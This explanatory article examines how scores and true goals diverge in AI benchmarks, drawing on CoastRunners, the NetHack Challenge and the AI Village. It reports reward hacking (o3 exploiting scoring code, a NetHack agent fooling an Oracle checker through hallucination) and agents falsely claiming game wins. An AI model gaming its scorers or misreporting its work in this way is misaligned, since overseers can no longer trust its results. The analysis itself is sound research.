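# When the reported score is not the real goal: proxy metrics in AI competitions and benchmarks

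## Scores, goals and how they come apart

AI benchmarks and competitions rank computer programs and their builders by a score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts; a competition adds entrants, a deadline and often a prize. Many of the programs are agents, which take a series of actions in a game, a driving simulator or a computer's command line instead of giving a single answer. The score is usually a proxy for what the organisers want, such as a finished race, a car that reaches its destination or software that somebody can use.

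The reported score is the number used to train, tune or rank an agent. The true objective is what the organisers or users want done. A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the true objective, and nearly every reported score is one. A mismatch exists when raising the reported score does not advance the true objective, or works against it.

### Why organisers use proxies

Measuring the true objective directly is often impossible or too expensive. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, point out that the true goal may take too long to compute, may be impossible to describe precisely, or may simply be unknown. Time is a common obstacle. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, gives the example of a journal editor who would like to know whether a study will replicate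 before accepting it, but nobody has that information at that point. Cost is another obstacle, as in Hanoi in 1902, where the French colonial government wanted fewer rats but could not run a continuous rat census, so it paid a bounty for each dead rat and later for each tail (John, Caldwell and colleagues, *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, 2024).

Rarity matters most for agents that learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and a training procedure makes the actions that earned reward more likely. If only a finished task earns reward, and a beginner never finishes one, the procedure has nothing to work with. Designers therefore often add partial credit, meaning points for progress on an unfinished task. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, discuss this practice under its technical name, reward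 shaping, and warn that it can change which behaviour earns the most; in their example, a boat-racing game, circling to hit the same targets paid better than finishing the course. (There is a safe form, "potential-based" shaping, in which an agent loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way forward, so that going in circles earns nothing.)

Another reason competitions settle for a proxy is that organisers have to put all the entrants on one scale to decide who came first. Even a goal with many parts therefore ends up as a single number.

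### Ten tasks and two agents

Suppose a competition sets ten tasks worth up to 100 points each, and its organisers want agents to finish the tasks. Agent A earns 80 points on every task but finishes none, for a total of 800. Agent B finishes seven and earns nothing on the other three, for a total of 700. A ranks first by total score, but B ranks first by completion count, the number of tasks finished in full, with seven to A's zero. This is a ranking reversal, in which the reported score and the true objective rank two entrants in opposite orders.

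The problem gets worse once the builders start tuning for total score. A's builders have 200 points left to gain, 20 on each task. Finishing one task adds 20 points, while gaining five points on every task adds 50 without finishing any. If the last points on a task are the hardest to gain, a team that tunes for total score will choose the small gains. Suppose the team finds a change that would let A finish seven tasks but score zero on the other three. The total would drop from 800 to 700, so the team would reject the change.

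B's builders can raise its score without reducing the number of tasks it finishes. Its missing 300 points are all in the three failed tasks, and half marks on each would bring B to 850. But there may be an easier way. Suppose B fails three tasks because it always attempts a risky last step, and a failed attempt forfeits all the points for that task. Stopping just before that step secures 80 points. An attempt that succeeds with probability $p$ earns $100p$ points on average, so attempting the step scores higher than stopping only if $p$ is above 0.8. B succeeds 70% of the time, so its best strategy under total score is to stop short on every task, as A does, and finish none.

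| Entrant | Total score | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| A as entered | 800 | 0 |
| A with five more points on every task | 850 | 0 |
| A after the change its builders threw away | 700 | 7 |
| B as entered | 700 | 7 |
| B with half marks on its three failed tasks | 850 | 7 |
| B stopping short on every task | 800 | 0 |

How bad this is depends on the true objective. If the tasks are deliveries, a van that covers 80% of the route has delivered nothing, and the organisers have ranked a useless entrant first. If the tasks are fields to weed, ten fields each four-fifths clear may well be better than seven clean ones and three untouched, which would make total score the better measure. The completion count also gives zero both to an agent that nearly finishes every task and to one that does nothing, so a team that has yet to finish a task learns little from it. Entrants with equal counts still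 need a tie-break.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people or agents optimise it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law.

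- Regressional: choosing the highest scores also chooses the largest lucky errors. If skill and luck are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally among entrants, then an entrant who scores 20 points above average is, on the best estimate, only 10 points better than average.
- Extremal: pushing a score to an extreme can carry the system into conditions where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for, so readings that predict damage well in ordinary weather mislead in a storm.
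- Causal: an intervention can raise the score without touching whatever made the score go along with the goal. A teacher who changes the grades in the register has not taught anybody anything.
- Adversarial: somebody with different aims exploits the measure. In Hanoi some residents began to breed rats for their tails.

The mechanisms often occur together, and sorting a real case into one of them can be a matter of judgement. The version of B that stops short is probably closest to the causal type, because it gains points by stopping rather than by finishing. Unit tests, the small automatic checks that programmers write for their own code, are a close parallel in software. Careful programmers tend to write them, so code that has them tends to be good. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes how a language model asked to add unit tests can produce passing ones without the careful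 development that made tests a sign of quality.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that only the regressional effect is unavoidable, because it occurs with any inexact measure. It is also fairly mild, since an entrant who scores 20 points above average but is probably only 10 points better is still a good pick. Any further harm from optimisation depends on the errors in the proxy, and some mathematical work has studied this relationship.

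Write $G$ for the true goal, $M$ for the proxy and $\xi$ for the discrepancy between them, so that $M = G + \xi$. Now keep only the options whose proxy value exceeds some threshold $m$, and raise the threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, sort what happens to the average of $G$ among the survivors into four outcomes:

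- No Goodhart effect: the proxy stays informative and the goal climbs to its maximum.
- Benign: among the top scorers the proxy stops being informative, yet the goal still climbs to its maximum.
- Weak: the goal stalls somewhere below its maximum.
- Strong: the goal sinks to its minimum.

When $G$ and $\xi$ both follow bell curves and $G$ varies more than $\xi$, the outcome is benign. If the two are also independent, the average goal among the survivors grows roughly as

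$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)}\, m,$$

so each extra point of score buys a fixed fraction of a point of real improvement. The strong outcome appears in a different example, in which very large errors are not especially rare and tend to go with poor options. There a search for the highest scores turns up options with enormous errors and almost no merit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier drawn the line between weak and strong as the line between optimisation that is useless and optimisation that is harmful, and their results also imply that a high correlation between score and goal beforehand is little protection.

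These models are stylised, and nobody running a competition knows the distribution of $\xi$, but they show that a divergence between score and goal need not be a disaster. John and colleagues reach a similar view with less mathematics. They argue that pressure towards divergence arises when the score has consequences for those it measures and can be raised in ways that do not serve the goal. This pressure may produce only a partial failure, or none if something else in the system holds it back. It can arise without anyone intending to cheat.

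### Who is pursuing the score

A training procedure can do all the optimising by itself. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that its designers wanted to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised that face and was much easier than stacking. It need not have understood what its designers wanted. Raising a score in a way its designers did not intend, without doing the task as meant, is usually called reward hacking or specification gaming.

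Reinforcement learning may make such behaviour more common in language models. On identical tasks, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version of V3 with further reinforcement learning. The paper calls this strong evidence of an association, while *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that reports the same figures, calls it suggestive. The gap is large, but "suggestive" seems right because the comparison covers only one pair of models.

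People can also do the optimising, in which case the agent itself may have no connection with the score. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test many variants in private and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 were equally good, the best score would on average be about two standard deviations above their true level, assuming independent, bell-shaped measurement errors. This is the regressional mechanism, and it doesn't require any model to cheat. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site publish every score, including those of private variants.

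The boat-racing agent had no general knowledge of what a race was for, so ignorance could explain its behaviour. Ignorance does not easily explain the behaviour of an agent that can read its instructions and report what they mean, such as OpenAI's model o3. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes tests of o3 on programming and research tasks. In some runs o3 exploited the scoring code instead of solving the problem. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one such plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On another task, adding an instruction not to cheat made almost no difference.

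o3 probably put the score ahead of the task because its training had rewarded similar behaviour, since METR notes that the model receives no reward for its scores in these evaluations. METR adds that a model might treat some tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. A model can also drift towards a score without further training. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a loop in which one model repeatedly revises its output and another grades it, and the grade can keep rising while the quality falls.

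### A poor metric and a broken scorer

In the ten-task example, the scoring program correctly applies the published rule, adding up the points to get 800 for A and 700 for B. The problem is the rule, which does not reflect what the organisers want. An ill-chosen metric like this differs from a faulty scorer, which fails to apply its own rule, and from a tampered one, which the agent has altered or deceived. If a bug gave B full marks for three tasks on which it submitted nothing, B would have 1,000 points, and switching from total score to completion count would not help, because the count would be wrong too.

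Organisers can distinguish a flawed rule from a faulty scorer by recomputing a suspicious score by hand from the published rule. If the result matches, they should review the rule, and if it does not, they should repair the scorer and score the entries again. The term "reward hacking" blurs this difference because, as *EvalSafetyGap* notes, people use it both for manipulating the test environment and for neglecting qualities that the test does not measure. Krakovna and colleagues likewise treat tampering with a reward and designing it badly as separate problems.

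Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that an invalid scoring path can produce a misleading result without any strategic behaviour by the agent. They measure the effect as the agent's score using the shortcut minus its score on the same task without it. They also describe cases that fall between a poor metric and a broken scorer. In one, the task was to construct an efficient sorting network, and the agent got full marks by submitting the best known answer, which was already public. The scorer correctly accepted the answer, but the result was not evidence that the agent could have found the network itself.

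### What counts as late

If the organisers of the ten-task competition notice the mismatch between the score and the goal before anyone enters, they can fix it by rewriting a rule. They have noticed it late if any one of three things has already happened.

A mismatch between the score and the goal gets harder to correct as a competition goes on. Once entrants have tuned their systems, A's builders have put months into partial progress, and switching to the completion count makes most of that work worthless. After the final ranking, the organisers must either let A keep first place or change the rules on entrants who followed them. Correction is hardest after others have published the results and acted on them, because somebody may have bought A to finish tasks.

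Chatbot Arena was audited only after it had become the standard way to compare language models, which happened soon after it opened in 2023. Singh and colleagues first questioned its organisers in November 2024, after noticing that one of their own models appeared in fewer comparisons than its rivals, and published their analysis in April 2025. Shao and colleagues also did their audit after the fact, examining 2,385 records of completed runs from 15 agent benchmarks. In one benchmark, Frontier Science, they found evidence of reward hacking in 67% of the records. Such audits can correct a score if the records were kept, but they can't recover the effort already spent on raising it.

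## CoastRunners and the AI Village: points without finished games

The boat race in which circling scored more points than finishing comes from CoastRunners, a video game. In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI describes training an agent on the game by reinforcement learning. Most players take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark of how well learning systems handle racing games.

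The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than anyone could get by completing the course normally.

More training would therefore not have fixed the agent's behavior. A race has a limited number of targets, but the boat can keep scoring in the lagoon for as long as it circles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full course has 40 targets and that each circuit of the lagoon takes ten seconds and hits three. After 14 circuits, or 140 seconds, the circling boat has hit 42 targets, more than any boat that finished the course. A better learner would only have found the lagoon sooner. The 20% higher score is not a sign of better driving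 either, since the human players were presumably trying to win the race. Their scores went along with finishing because they wanted to finish. Once an agent was trained on the score alone, a high score no longer implied finishing, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

The researchers discovered the mismatch from the agent's behaviour after they had trained it. The score alone would have looked like a great success. The discovery was only slightly late, because the benchmark was internal and no outside team had tuned a system for it.

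OpenAI proposed several remedies besides designing rewards more carefully. An agent could learn by imitating human players, nearly all of whom try to complete the course. People could also judge the agent's attempts during training, and even a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. Or the agent could train on many similar games, so that it would infer that the goal of a race is usually to finish. But OpenAI warned that an agent used to games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat doing so as unimportant where the stakes are much higher. These were research directions, and OpenAI's account reports no test of them on CoastRunners.

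### Dense rewards and sparse goals

Rewarding only a finished race would have removed the incentive to circle, but an untrained agent might never have received any reward. Designers call this a sparse reward. A dense reward also credits steps along the way. Suppose a task needs ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts ($4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$). If each correct choice is rewarded, the same agent soon receives some reward, because its first choice is right one time in four.

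Designers mostly arrive at dense rewards by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experienced practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% had used trial and error to design their latest reward function, the rule that assigns points. The researchers then watched 30 people do the same. The participants came from four American research universities and included 17 doctoral students and seven advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to train the best agent they could, and the top ten earned a small cash bonus.

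In this toy task, an agent moves about a small grid for 200 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true objective is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. Participants set four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. They could have given 1 point for every fed step and 0 otherwise, which all the available learning algorithms could handle, but 97% added other rewards or penalties.

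Most of the results were wrong. When the food and water were in opposite corners, 16 of the 30 reward functions (53%) made some unintended behaviour the best strategy. One participant chose these values:

| State of the agent | Points per step |
|---|---|
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Fed, thirsty | −0.35 |
| Hungry, thirsty | −1 |

The designer scored the four states by how good each one seemed. But the agent maximises the total reward over the whole episode, which here means standing at the water and drinking forever without eating. A hungry agent there still gets 0.3 a step, while walking to the food risks thirst at −1 a step. This is much the same mistake as the lagoon in CoastRunners, made here by a designer who knew the task and was trying to encode it. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants reasoned about how good each state was, and only 30%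 remarked on how rewards add up.

Trial and error can also leave a designer with a reward function that suits only the algorithm used in the trials. The researchers tested 5,196 reward functions on one simple algorithm under different settings, such as how heavily it discounts later rewards, and ranked the functions by the true objective each time. The rankings were barely correlated, at 0.04 to 0.12 on a scale where 1 means the same order. They also compared different algorithms on a smaller set of reward functions. One function produced 232,055 fed steps over 5,000 training episodes with one algorithm and 107 with another. The researchers had picked that pair for its extreme gap, but in 30 fresh runs of each, the averages were still far apart, at about 139,000 and 15,000.

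They report that 68% of participants made this second mistake, but that figure deserves less weight than the 53%. It covers only 22 people, and it counts anyone who discarded a reward function that beat their final one by 20,000 fed steps with any of three standard algorithms. Over 5,000 episodes, that is an average of four steps per 200-step episode. The whole study also used only one task. Still, if so many trained people misstate a goal this simple, OpenAI's advice to design rewards carefully is unlikely to be enough.

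Booth and colleagues recommend specifying two rewards, a sparse one that defines the real task and a dense one that helps the agent learn. Designers can then train the agent on the dense reward and judge it by the sparse one. CoastRunners used one score for both training and evaluation, so the benchmark could not have exposed the failure.

### Telling the agent what the goal is

With a language model, designers can also state the goal in words. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tried this on Boat Race, a small text-based game similar to CoastRunners in which arrow tiles on a circuit give a reward. With no stated goal, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off one arrow tile, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored −9 on a measure of real progress that the agent could not see. When told to complete laps, the same Qwen model scored 22. Stating the goal helped,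 but it did not give the model the ability to pursue that goal as well as a version that reasons at length before acting, which scored 48 with no stated goal.

The AI Village gave language-model agents a goal in words, with no automatic score. The Village is a long-running public experiment by AI Digest, a charitable project. Agents from several companies share a group chat, and each has its own computer. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that an agent receives a screenshot, chooses an action such as a click, and receives a new screenshot. Each agent also keeps notes as a memory.

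From 18 to 22 August 2025, seven agents had three hours a day to play. In the opening message, which appears in AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025), the organisers asked for as many completed games as possible but promised victory to the agent with the "most impressive game-playing skills". They also forbade cheating and told agents that chose a game with no ending to aim for a similarly impressive achievement. They did not say how to weigh the number of completed games against the quality of play.

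The agents chose their own games. Binksmith, in *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, gives the organisers' account:

| Agent | Games | Furthest point |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minesweeper | No win; a day and a half went on a score spreadsheet |
| Grok 4 | Chess, Minesweeper | No finished game |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Mahjong Solitaire, Heroes of History, Sudoku | No tiles matched, no tutorial completed, no puzzle solved |
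| o3 | 2048, for one session | Spent the rest of the week on spreadsheets |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | More than 19, including Tetris | Some progress in Progress Knight, a game that mostly involves waiting |
| Claude Opus 4 | Minesweeper, 2048, Hurdle | One of six Hurdle word puzzles; a 256 tile in 2048 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chess, Solitaire, Sudoku, Minesweeper, 2048 | Just over 3,000 points in 2048 |

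The organisers counted zero games won. Hurdle is a series of six word puzzles, and Opus 4 solved the first, so the total would be one if each puzzle counted as a game.

In 2048, partial progress can look better than it is. The player merges pairs of equal numbered tiles, doubling the number each time, until one reaches 2,048. Points add up whether or not the player gets there, as they do in the dungeon game NetHack. Opus 4's 256 tile was only three doublings short, but a 2,048 tile requires merging tiles that add up to eight times as much, on a board that keeps filling up.

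With everyone level on zero, the organisers fell back on impressiveness and chose Opus 4, for its Hurdle puzzle and its progress in 2048.

### Two accounts of the same week

AI Digest's public timeline lists a different winner. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote the entry, put Opus 4.1 ahead with two completions, Mahjong Solitaire and a 2048 score of 2,868. It gave Opus 4 one completion, a game of Minesweeper in 108 seconds. The entry carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies.

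None of the three games reported as completed was actually finished. According to Binksmith, Opus 4.1 opened the Mahjong game, clicked on tiles that did not match, and declared victory without having removed a single pair. In Minesweeper, Opus 4 announced that it had flagged all ten mines and that the counter showed none left, but its screen showed four flags and a counter at six. The timeline itself lists Opus 4.1's best tile in 2048 as 256, so the score may be right, but the game was unfinished.

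Sonnet 4.5 probably relied on what the agents had written about themselves, while Binksmith compared their claims with their screens. Sonnet 4.5 also wrote AI Digest's profile *Claude Opus 4.1*, where it repeats the Mahjong win as fact and jokes that the agent mentioned it about seventeen times. But in the message quoted there, Opus 4.1 says only that the game loaded perfectly. A longer version in the timeline adds "good progress matching pairs", which is still not a win. The timeline has other similar errors. In the following week's entry, AI Digest credits Opus 4 with its first 128 tile, although the agent had already made a 256.

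Binksmith's account is more credible than the timeline's, and it reverses the ranking of Opus 4.1 and Opus 4. The cause differs from that in CoastRunners, where the game counted every target correctly. Counting completed games was a reasonable measure for the Village, but the timeline's count included games nobody had finished. It is hard to say whether the agents were misreading their screens or misrepresenting them. Binksmith leaves the question open, though he notes that they seem to imagine success much more often than failure.

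The organisers published their account on their blog, AI Village, on 28 August, six days after the contest. That November, the timeline still listed Opus 4.1 as the likely winner.

### Solvers and the games of June 2026

By June 2026 the Village had more than 15 agents, many much more capable than before, and false claims were no longer the main problem. In the week of 15 June the organisers gave the strongest agents a charitable goal and asked the rest to beat as many games as they could. AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026) covers both groups in a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of the game players wrote programs that answered arithmetic quizzes in a loop, and counted each answer as a completed game. One agent's count passed two million on the third day.

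On the fourth day an organiser told them that this had "basically zero impressiveness" and that arithmetic was not a video game. By the end of the fifth, the group had finished sixteen different games, many of them text adventures from the 1980s. If each sum had counted as a game, those sixteen would have added almost nothing to a total of two million.

The following week, the organisers changed the goal to "Beat the hardest game you can!". They said that many agents had used solvers, programs that work out the moves, instead of playing the games themselves, so they banned code and cheats and asked the agents to play through the screen as a person would (AI Digest, *Beat the hardest game you can!*, 2026). A completion count would correctly record a game finished with a solver, but the organisers wanted to see what the agents could do as players, and a solver's win showed little about that.

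The ban restricted the method of play but did not define what counted as hard. Claude Opus 4.6 began with Suspended, which it described as one of the hardest text adventures ever made, but had moved on to Sudoku by the second day. It finished the week with twelve wins, ranging from the adventure Infidel, where it scored the full 400 points, to Hangman. Sonnet 4.6, which again wrote the summary, called this breadth the most impressive of the week, although the goal had been difficulty. Claude Haiku 4.5 collected more than 13 wins in Hangman and Arithmetic, the latter despite the previous week's ruling.

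These totals also come from a machine-written summary, and some of the wins are doubtful. DeepSeek-V3.2, for instance, claimed a forced checkmate that it never played out, and a win in Hunt the Wumpus from an arrow that flew at random after the model mistyped a command. The text adventures are easier to verify because the game prints the final score in the log.

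## The NetHack Challenge: in-game score and winning

Counting finished games cannot rank entrants if nobody finishes one. This happened in the AI Village's first games week, when all seven agents tied on zero and the organisers chose a winner by impressiveness. The organisers of the NetHack Challenge, a 2021 competition for programs that play the game NetHack, expected the same problem, so their rules included the game's own score as a fallback, which ended up deciding the whole ranking.

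NetHack dates from 1987 and draws its dungeon in text characters. The player has one life, and the game generates a new dungeon every time. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) explains that, to win, the player has to reach the bottom of the dungeon, some 50 levels down, and take the Amulet of Yendor from a high priest. The player then has to carry it back to the top, cross the Elemental Planes and offer it to the character's god on the Astral Plane. The god makes the character a demigod, so players call winning "ascending". A winning game can last hundreds of thousands of steps, and people often need years to master NetHack.

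Points are easier to earn than a win. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *BALROG*, a set of game tests for language models, list killing monsters, identifying objects, eating, collecting gold and ascending (winning the game) among the things that earn points. Going deeper also adds points, but new monsters keep appearing on every level, so a player who stays near the entrance can keep scoring for as long as the character survives.

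### A tie-break that became the contest

Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, describe how they and their fellow organisers ranked the entrants. They compared three numbers, moving to the next only if the previous one was equal:

1. the number of ascensions in the test games
2. the median in-game score, which is the middle value when all the scores are in order
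3. the mean in-game score

The contest ran for 144 days, with 483 registered entrants, 631 submissions and $20,000 in prizes. In the development phase, from June to October, each submission played 512 games within two hours. Seventeen entrants advanced to a test phase in the last two weeks of October, when each could enter three submissions to play 4,096 games apiece.

No agent ascended in more than half a million evaluation games, according to the organisers' results report on the NetHack Challenge website. All entrants therefore tied on ascensions, the first ranking criterion, and were ranked by median score. Mean score would have mattered only if two medians had tied. A single ascension would have outranked any median score, but a team that saw no realistic chance of one had good reason to work on raising its score.

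The winner was AutoAscend, a bot that ran on hand-written rules without a neural network. Its median score was about 5,300 points, which Hambro and colleagues rated only just above beginner level. Such "symbolic" bots took the top three places overall, and AutoAscend's median was nearly three times that of the best entrant in the neural-network track, a hybrid called RAPH. The organisers concluded that symbolic methods were well ahead of deep reinforcement learning on NetHack. That is probably right, but the threefold gap is in points, and some of the entrants collected points in ways that had little to do with winning.

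### Playing for the median

A median takes no account of how far above the middle a good game ends. Suppose an agent plays five games, with these invented scores:

| Change to the agent | Five scores | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 9,000, 30,000 | 5,000 | 9,400 |
| Doubles its best game | 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 9,000, 60,000 | 5,000 | 15,400 |
| Quits every game at 6,000 | 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 6,000, 6,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
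| Plays its two worst games more safely | 5,000, 5,500, 5,500, 9,000, 30,000 | 5,500 | 11,000 |

The agent's builders can move up the ranking only by raising the scores of its poorer games. Their rank stays the same if the agent does better in its best game, the one in which it has come closest to winning, or if it quits early.

The organisers of the NetHack Challenge made agents rotate through the game's 13 roles so that teams would build general players. Barbarians, Monks, Samurai and Valkyries tended to score well, while Healers, Rogues, Tourists and Wizards did badly. Many teams designed their strategies around the weak roles. Team Kakao Brain, for instance, trained separate neural networks for five of them and gave each network extra rewards suited to its role. The Wizard network was rewarded for killing monsters with spells, and the Tourist network for killing them with thrown objects.

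Some agents stopped playing a game once they had passed a certain score, to save time for the remaining games. Agents had two hours for 512 games, or about 14 seconds per game if played one after another. Hambro and colleagues found signs of early stopping in the scores of RAPH and the second-placed symbolic bot.

Other agents stayed on the top levels of the dungeon and killed whatever appeared there, a strategy the organisers called camping. Monsters near the entrance are less dangerous, so a Tourist or a Healer lives longer and collects more points there. The exploration records of RAPH and the third-placed neural entrant suggest that their builders had restricted them to the first level. These agents could still reach a lower level by accident, by falling through a hole or teleporting.

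Camping probably also made agents starve. Characters need to eat, and an agent that doesn't explore can easily run out of food. Hambro and colleagues found that deaths after fainting from hunger were very common, and they think that staying on the top levels likely contributed. They did not test this, and some agents may have been bad at eating. AutoAscend's builders reported a significant improvement from three simple rules, especially for roles that are poor at fighting. The bot ate fresh, safe corpses until it was full, ate stored rations if it was hungry and had no corpse, and prayed if it was about to faint, at most once every 500 turns.

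A character that starves can't ascend, but starving late in a game does little harm to the agent's median score. Once the character has more points than the agent typically gets, scoring more doesn't improve the agent's ranking.

### Is the score a sign of good play?

Hambro and colleagues concede that points do not directly measure progress towards ascending, but argue that a high score generally goes with good play. As evidence, they cite an average score of 6.98 million in a sample of 20,000 winning games played by people on the public server alt.org.

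That average comes only from winning games, so it cannot show whether an agent with a median score of 5,000 is closer to winning than one with 2,000. The organisers needed to know this to justify the tie-break. The people in the sample were also trying to win, much as the human players of CoastRunners were trying to finish the race. They earned points on the way to the Amulet, but an agent tuned for points does not need to go near it.

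A player can also win with very few points. The minimum score for an ascension is 12,200, less than a five-hundredth of the average, and some experts try to win with as low a score as possible. A few of the challenge's bots scored more than 100,000 in games that they lost. If games were ranked by score alone, such a loss would place above a minimum-score win, with more than eight times as many points. The organisers' rule of ranking ascensions first prevented this, but only if somebody ascended.

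The evidence that the score tracks progress in the game is better for weak players not tuned for score. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models play NetHack, first with basic commands such as single steps and then with ready-made skills such as "explore". With the skills, all three measures rose: the average score from 84 to 318, the average deepest level from 1.2 to 2.9, and BALROG's estimate of progress towards winning from 0.7% to 2.0%.

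Cupiał and colleagues then trained two small models by reinforcement learning, using the increase in score as the reward. The models still went deeper, so rewarding points does not always lead to camping. Those with skills gained about seven times as many levels as those without. For a beginner, going downstairs may be one of the easier ways to score. Scoring and descending may become separate aims only once an agent, or its builder, has learned how dangerous the next level is.

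Ranking by score probably did not produce the wrong overall winner in 2021. AutoAscend had routines for solving Sokoban, a set of puzzle levels that an agent camping on the first level would never reach. About one in 20 of its Valkyries scored over 30,000, and similar shares reached dungeon level 10 or experience level 10 (gained mainly by killing monsters), though usually not all in the same game. The neural track's result is more doubtful, since its winner appears to have camped and stopped early. The main harm was probably wasted effort, because the teams' work on keeping a Tourist alive near the entrance did little to help an agent retrieve the Amulet.

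### What the organisers knew, and when

The organisers expected points to decide the contest when they announced it on 9 June 2021, in Meta AI's *Launching the NetHack Challenge at NeurIPS 2021* (2021). According to the blog post quoted in Engadget's *Facebook wants an AI that can beat the 'hardest game'*, they wanted agents that could win reliably or, in "the more likely scenario", collect as many points as they could. They also knew that a high score and a win did not always go together. Several of them had built the NetHack Learning Environment, the software through which the agents played, and knew that experienced players sometimes try to win with a minimal score.

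The organisers seem to have underestimated how many teams would act on the difference between score and winning. They discovered this after the test phase, when they examined where the finalists' characters had been, how long they had lived and what had killed them. They write in the results report that they "learnt" that score and ascensions are "not always well-aligned", and that the objective may need a rethink. They wanted to keep the median, because it rewards agents that cope with every role, but were less sure about applying it to the game's score.

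Hambro and colleagues suggested giving credit for achievements along the way, as Junethack, a tournament for human players, does. Camping would then earn very little. But somebody has to write a program that recognises each achievement, and an agent may find a flaw in that program.

One such gap appeared in a standard NetHack Learning Environment task, which is to reach the Oracle, a character who lives between levels five and nine. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent that was credited with doing this in an unprecedented 40% of its attempts. The agent had learned to make its character hallucinate, a condition in which the game draws monsters as other creatures. The checking program looked only for the Oracle's symbol next to the character, so the agent could pass on level one by standing beside a monster drawn as the Oracle. Checking the character's actual location would have fixed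 the scorer, and the goal of reaching the Oracle was still reasonable.

### Measuring progress from human games

Three years after the contest, Paglieri and colleagues, including Tim Rocktäschel, who had helped organise the challenge, left the in-game score out of BALROG. They used a large set of human games to estimate, for each dungeon level and experience level, the probability that a player who reaches it will go on to win.

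An agent's progression is the higher of two such probabilities. If it reaches dungeon level $d$ and experience level $x$, then

$$\text{progression} = \max\bigl(P(\text{win} \mid d),\; P(\text{win} \mid x)\bigr),$$

where both probabilities come from the human games. Paglieri and colleagues set the starting position to 0% and ascension to 100%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of people who reach dungeon level 10 eventually win, and 6% of those who reach experience level 8. An agent that reaches both gets 6%.

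This stops an agent from collecting points forever in one place, which was the worst feature of the score. An agent that stays put can still gain experience levels, but there are only 30, and killing more monsters after level 30 adds nothing. An expert who wins with 12,200 points now gets full marks.

However, the measure does not distinguish well between weak players. Of the 13 language models that Paglieri and colleagues tested on text alone in 2024, seven scored exactly 0%. The best, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57%.

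A progression of 25% means that about a quarter of the people who got as far went on to win, not that the agent had a one-in-four chance of winning. People who reach a deep level have usually picked up the armour, weapons and experience they need to survive there. An agent can get the same credit by rushing downstairs without them. The formula takes the higher of the two probabilities, so a low experience level does not reduce the agent's score. The agent also keeps the credit if it dies a moment later.

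Under BALROG's formula, an agent that dived to dungeon level 11 at experience level 1 and died on arrival would outscore a careful agent that ended on dungeon level 8, unless the careful agent's experience level made up the difference. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, because diving increases depth without building the strength that made depth a good indicator for human players.

Using the lower of the two probabilities would remove the reward for diving. But it would also penalize the legitimate human strategy of killing as little as possible, which players use because more dangerous monsters appear at high experience levels. Another option is to estimate the chance of winning from dungeon level and experience level together, so that an agent at dungeon level 11 and experience level 1 is compared only with people in the same position. There may be too few such people for a reliable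 estimate.

### NetHack in 2026

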